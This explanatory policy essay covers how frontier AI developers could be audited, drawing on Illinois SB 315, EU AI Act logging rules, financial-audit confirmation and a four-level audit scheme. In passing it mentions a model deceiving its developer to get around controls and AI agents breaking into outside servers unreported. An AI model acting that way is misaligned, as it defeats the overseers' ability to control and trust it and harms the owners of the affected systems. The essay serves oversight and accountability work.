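Illinois's 72-hour deadline applies only to critical incidents, most kinds of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If an agent broke into a server like Australia's Medicare portal and nobody was hurt, the incident would probably not qualify. The 72 hours start only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company that searches its logs slowly gets more time.

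Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate any federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, including on audits, and that developers could then follow those rules instead of the state's.

### European rules on keeping logs

Auditors can examine a system's logs only if someone has kept them. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants for employers or assess borrowers for banks. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

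Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* describes this wording as a recognition that many high-risk systems run in the cloud. A bank that runs a credit-scoring model on its own servers would have to keep the logs itself. If it sends each application to the provider's cloud, the provider may hold the only log, though the bank could negotiate for copies in its contract.

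None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but days before then, an amending law postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing the logging rules.

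Six months is also rather short. The sharecroppers of Phillips County waited 13 months to learn of some charges. A rejected job applicant who took that long to suspect a fault might find that the employer and the provider had both lawfully deleted the log. Even if the log still existed, the three articles wouldn't entitle the applicant to a copy.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its main attraction is that evaluators paid by the government wouldn't depend on the companies for future work.

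Boeing's 737 MAX shows why that independence matters. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees act on its behalf, and Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management.

They nevertheless prefer private auditors under public oversight. Governments struggle to match the salaries of AI specialists, and an official inside a company could use the position to harass it for political reasons. Private auditors reduce both problems, though they may become reluctant to upset the companies that hire them.

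### What financial auditors do

Suppose a company's books show $12 million in the bank and $3 million owed by a customer. The auditor writes to the bank and the customer to confirm both amounts, because the company might have forged its own bank statements and invoices.

This is called confirmation. The PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, sets out the procedure in *AS 2310* (2023). The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, and sends the requests and receives the replies directly so that the company can't alter them. If a customer doesn't answer, the auditor follows up and, if there is still no reply, looks for other evidence, such as a later payment or a carrier's delivery papers.

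An auditor asking another party to confirm a balance can state the figure and ask whether it is right, or leave a blank for the other party to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence because the other party can't agree with the company's figure without checking it, but fewer people return it. An auditor checking Henry Williams's account could have asked the cotton buyer how much he paid for the 17 bales, without mentioning the landlord's price. The auditor would also have had to consider whether the buyer was too friendly with the landlord to answer honestly.

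The older American standard required auditors to confirm customers' debts but not cash held by banks. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said that this "does not make sense", according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*. Under the new standard, auditors must check cash with an outside source too. Some banks let them look up the balance through a read-only account instead of writing a letter.

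### Outside confirmation for AI records

Some AI records have an equivalent of the bank, and others don't:

| What the developer says | Who could confirm it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It used this many rented chips for this long | The cloud company | The cloud company may own part of the developer |
| The model that auditors tested is the one on sale | Customers who saved its answers | Small changes are hard to detect |
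| An agent did only this on an outside website | The website's owner | The owner may not have kept a log |
| An outside laboratory tested the model | The laboratory | A contract may limit what it can say |
| A request used this many hidden reasoning tokens | Nobody outside the provider | There is no second record |

Read-only access to the provider's system wouldn't let an auditor independently verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens, because the provider would still be the source of that number. Read-only access to a bank account works because the records come from the bank rather than the company under audit.

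Confirmation is also better for checking the entries in a record than for finding omissions. Financial auditors partly deal with this by asking a bank about its other dealings with the company, such as loans the company didn't mention. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise ask a cloud company for every account the developer held, including any missing from the developer's list.

It is much harder to find an unreported break-in by an AI agent, because the auditor doesn't know which website to ask. The auditor could pick agent runs at random from the developer's logs and contact the owners of the sites they visited. But if one run in a million involved a break-in, a 95 per cent chance of including at least one would take

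$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3 \text{ million runs}$$

Software could first pick out suspicious runs, such as those in which a site had refused the agent access, and the auditor could then write to a few dozen site owners instead of sending three million letters. The auditor would need to be able to run this search on the original logs.

SB 315 doesn't mention confirmation, but it requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and an auditor could argue that these include asking outsiders. The developer's right to impose confidentiality might make this difficult, because a website's owner won't know what to look for if the auditor can't say which run is under review. A blank form would help here too, since the auditor could ask what the server recorded on a particular morning without describing what the agent did.

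### Four levels of access

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they can support:

| Level | Length | Records the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Some internal documents, plus access to several versions of a model | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Unredacted safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, compute allocation records | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
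| 3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs and full compute accounts, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced companies. They think the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and would gain work if audits became common.

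SB 315 doesn't specify an audit level. It provides for access to unredacted documents and a detailed review of internal controls, which looks most like the second level, although an auditor who asked for little could deliver something closer to the first. Audits at either level can find carelessness, and a second-level audit can also reveal that a company published only its best test results. Neither is likely to catch a company that keeps a false log and has trained its staff to defend it.

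### Security, secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and detailed security documents would help an attacker. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reported that some industry groups still objected to the audit requirement after the bill passed.

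Companies in other fields share secrets with outsiders under controlled conditions. When one company considers buying another, a separate "clean team" may read confidential files and keep the findings from managers who could misuse them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, along with monitored laptops and review on the developer's premises. Different auditors could examine different parts of the company, so that none saw everything. Auditors could also run tests inside a sealed area of a chip, which would hide the model from the auditors and the auditors' questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

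Having auditors read records on site seems a reasonable way to guard against theft. The ban on notes and copies that SB 315 allows is harder to defend, because without notes an auditor may be unable to show later what a document said, and another auditor couldn't repeat the work. A developer could keep the notes in a locked room and let the auditor take away only a hash of each document, which would show whether someone had changed the document before the next audit.

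Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. Even a developer with just over $500 million in revenue would spend only about 0.2 per cent of it on a $1 million audit, and smaller developers don't have to pay for one. A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem. In January 2026 probably only a few hundred people worked full-time at the specialist organisations and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI, and METR had between 21 and 50 staff.

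### Paying the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. Auditors in other fields have gone easy on important clients despite similar rules. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The Act's ban on financial interests might not prevent this kind of arrangement, since it doesn't say whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

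A common test of an auditor's independence in other industries is whether one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An audit firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven clients to pass at 15 per cent and ten to pass at 10. There may not be ten companies that need an Illinois audit, and they won't all hire the same firm. A large accounting firm could pass easily because it has thousands of other clients, but it would need to recruit or subcontract AI specialists.

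Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could collect the fees and hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse a particular scheme because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but at their third level they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Illinois could build on SB 315, which already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the Act. Lawmakers could add the audit fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditors.
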